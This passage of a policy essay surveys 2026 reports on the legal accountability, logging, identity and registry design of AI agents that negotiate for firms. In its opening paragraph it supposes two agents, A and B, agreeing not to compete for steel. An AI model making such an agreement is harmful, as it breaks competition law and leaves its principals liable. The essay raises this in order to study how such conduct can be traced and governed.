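Existing law still applies to what agents do. Four British regulators told ministers in November 2026 that this was true of personal AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*. A promise between A and B not to compete for steel could therefore break competition law even if no human suggested it. It is less clear who else would be liable. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

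*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions, and asks developers to log its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. In a negotiation, an opponent would most like to read those entries, so the logging rule needs an equally clear rule about who can read the logs. When agents from several organisations work together, the document makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent, but A and B might have no such operator.

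*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan for a demonstration project by NIST, the American standards agency. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists identification, authorisation, delegation and logging among the project's possible topics, but the project will focus on agents inside a single organisation.

Public registries have not solved the problem either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain. Most of the registered identities were placeholders, and rating manipulation was widespread. The study recommends accepting only ratings that come from verifiable transactions.

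*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a San Francisco meeting where internet standards groups discussed how to trace an agent's actions back to the person who delegated them. Flanagan asks what identifying agents reveals about the people they act for. For A, a permanent public identifier would let all 40 partners connect a concession on one contract with the agent they face on another. A safer design would use a different identifier for each contract and let only the auditor trace them all back to A.
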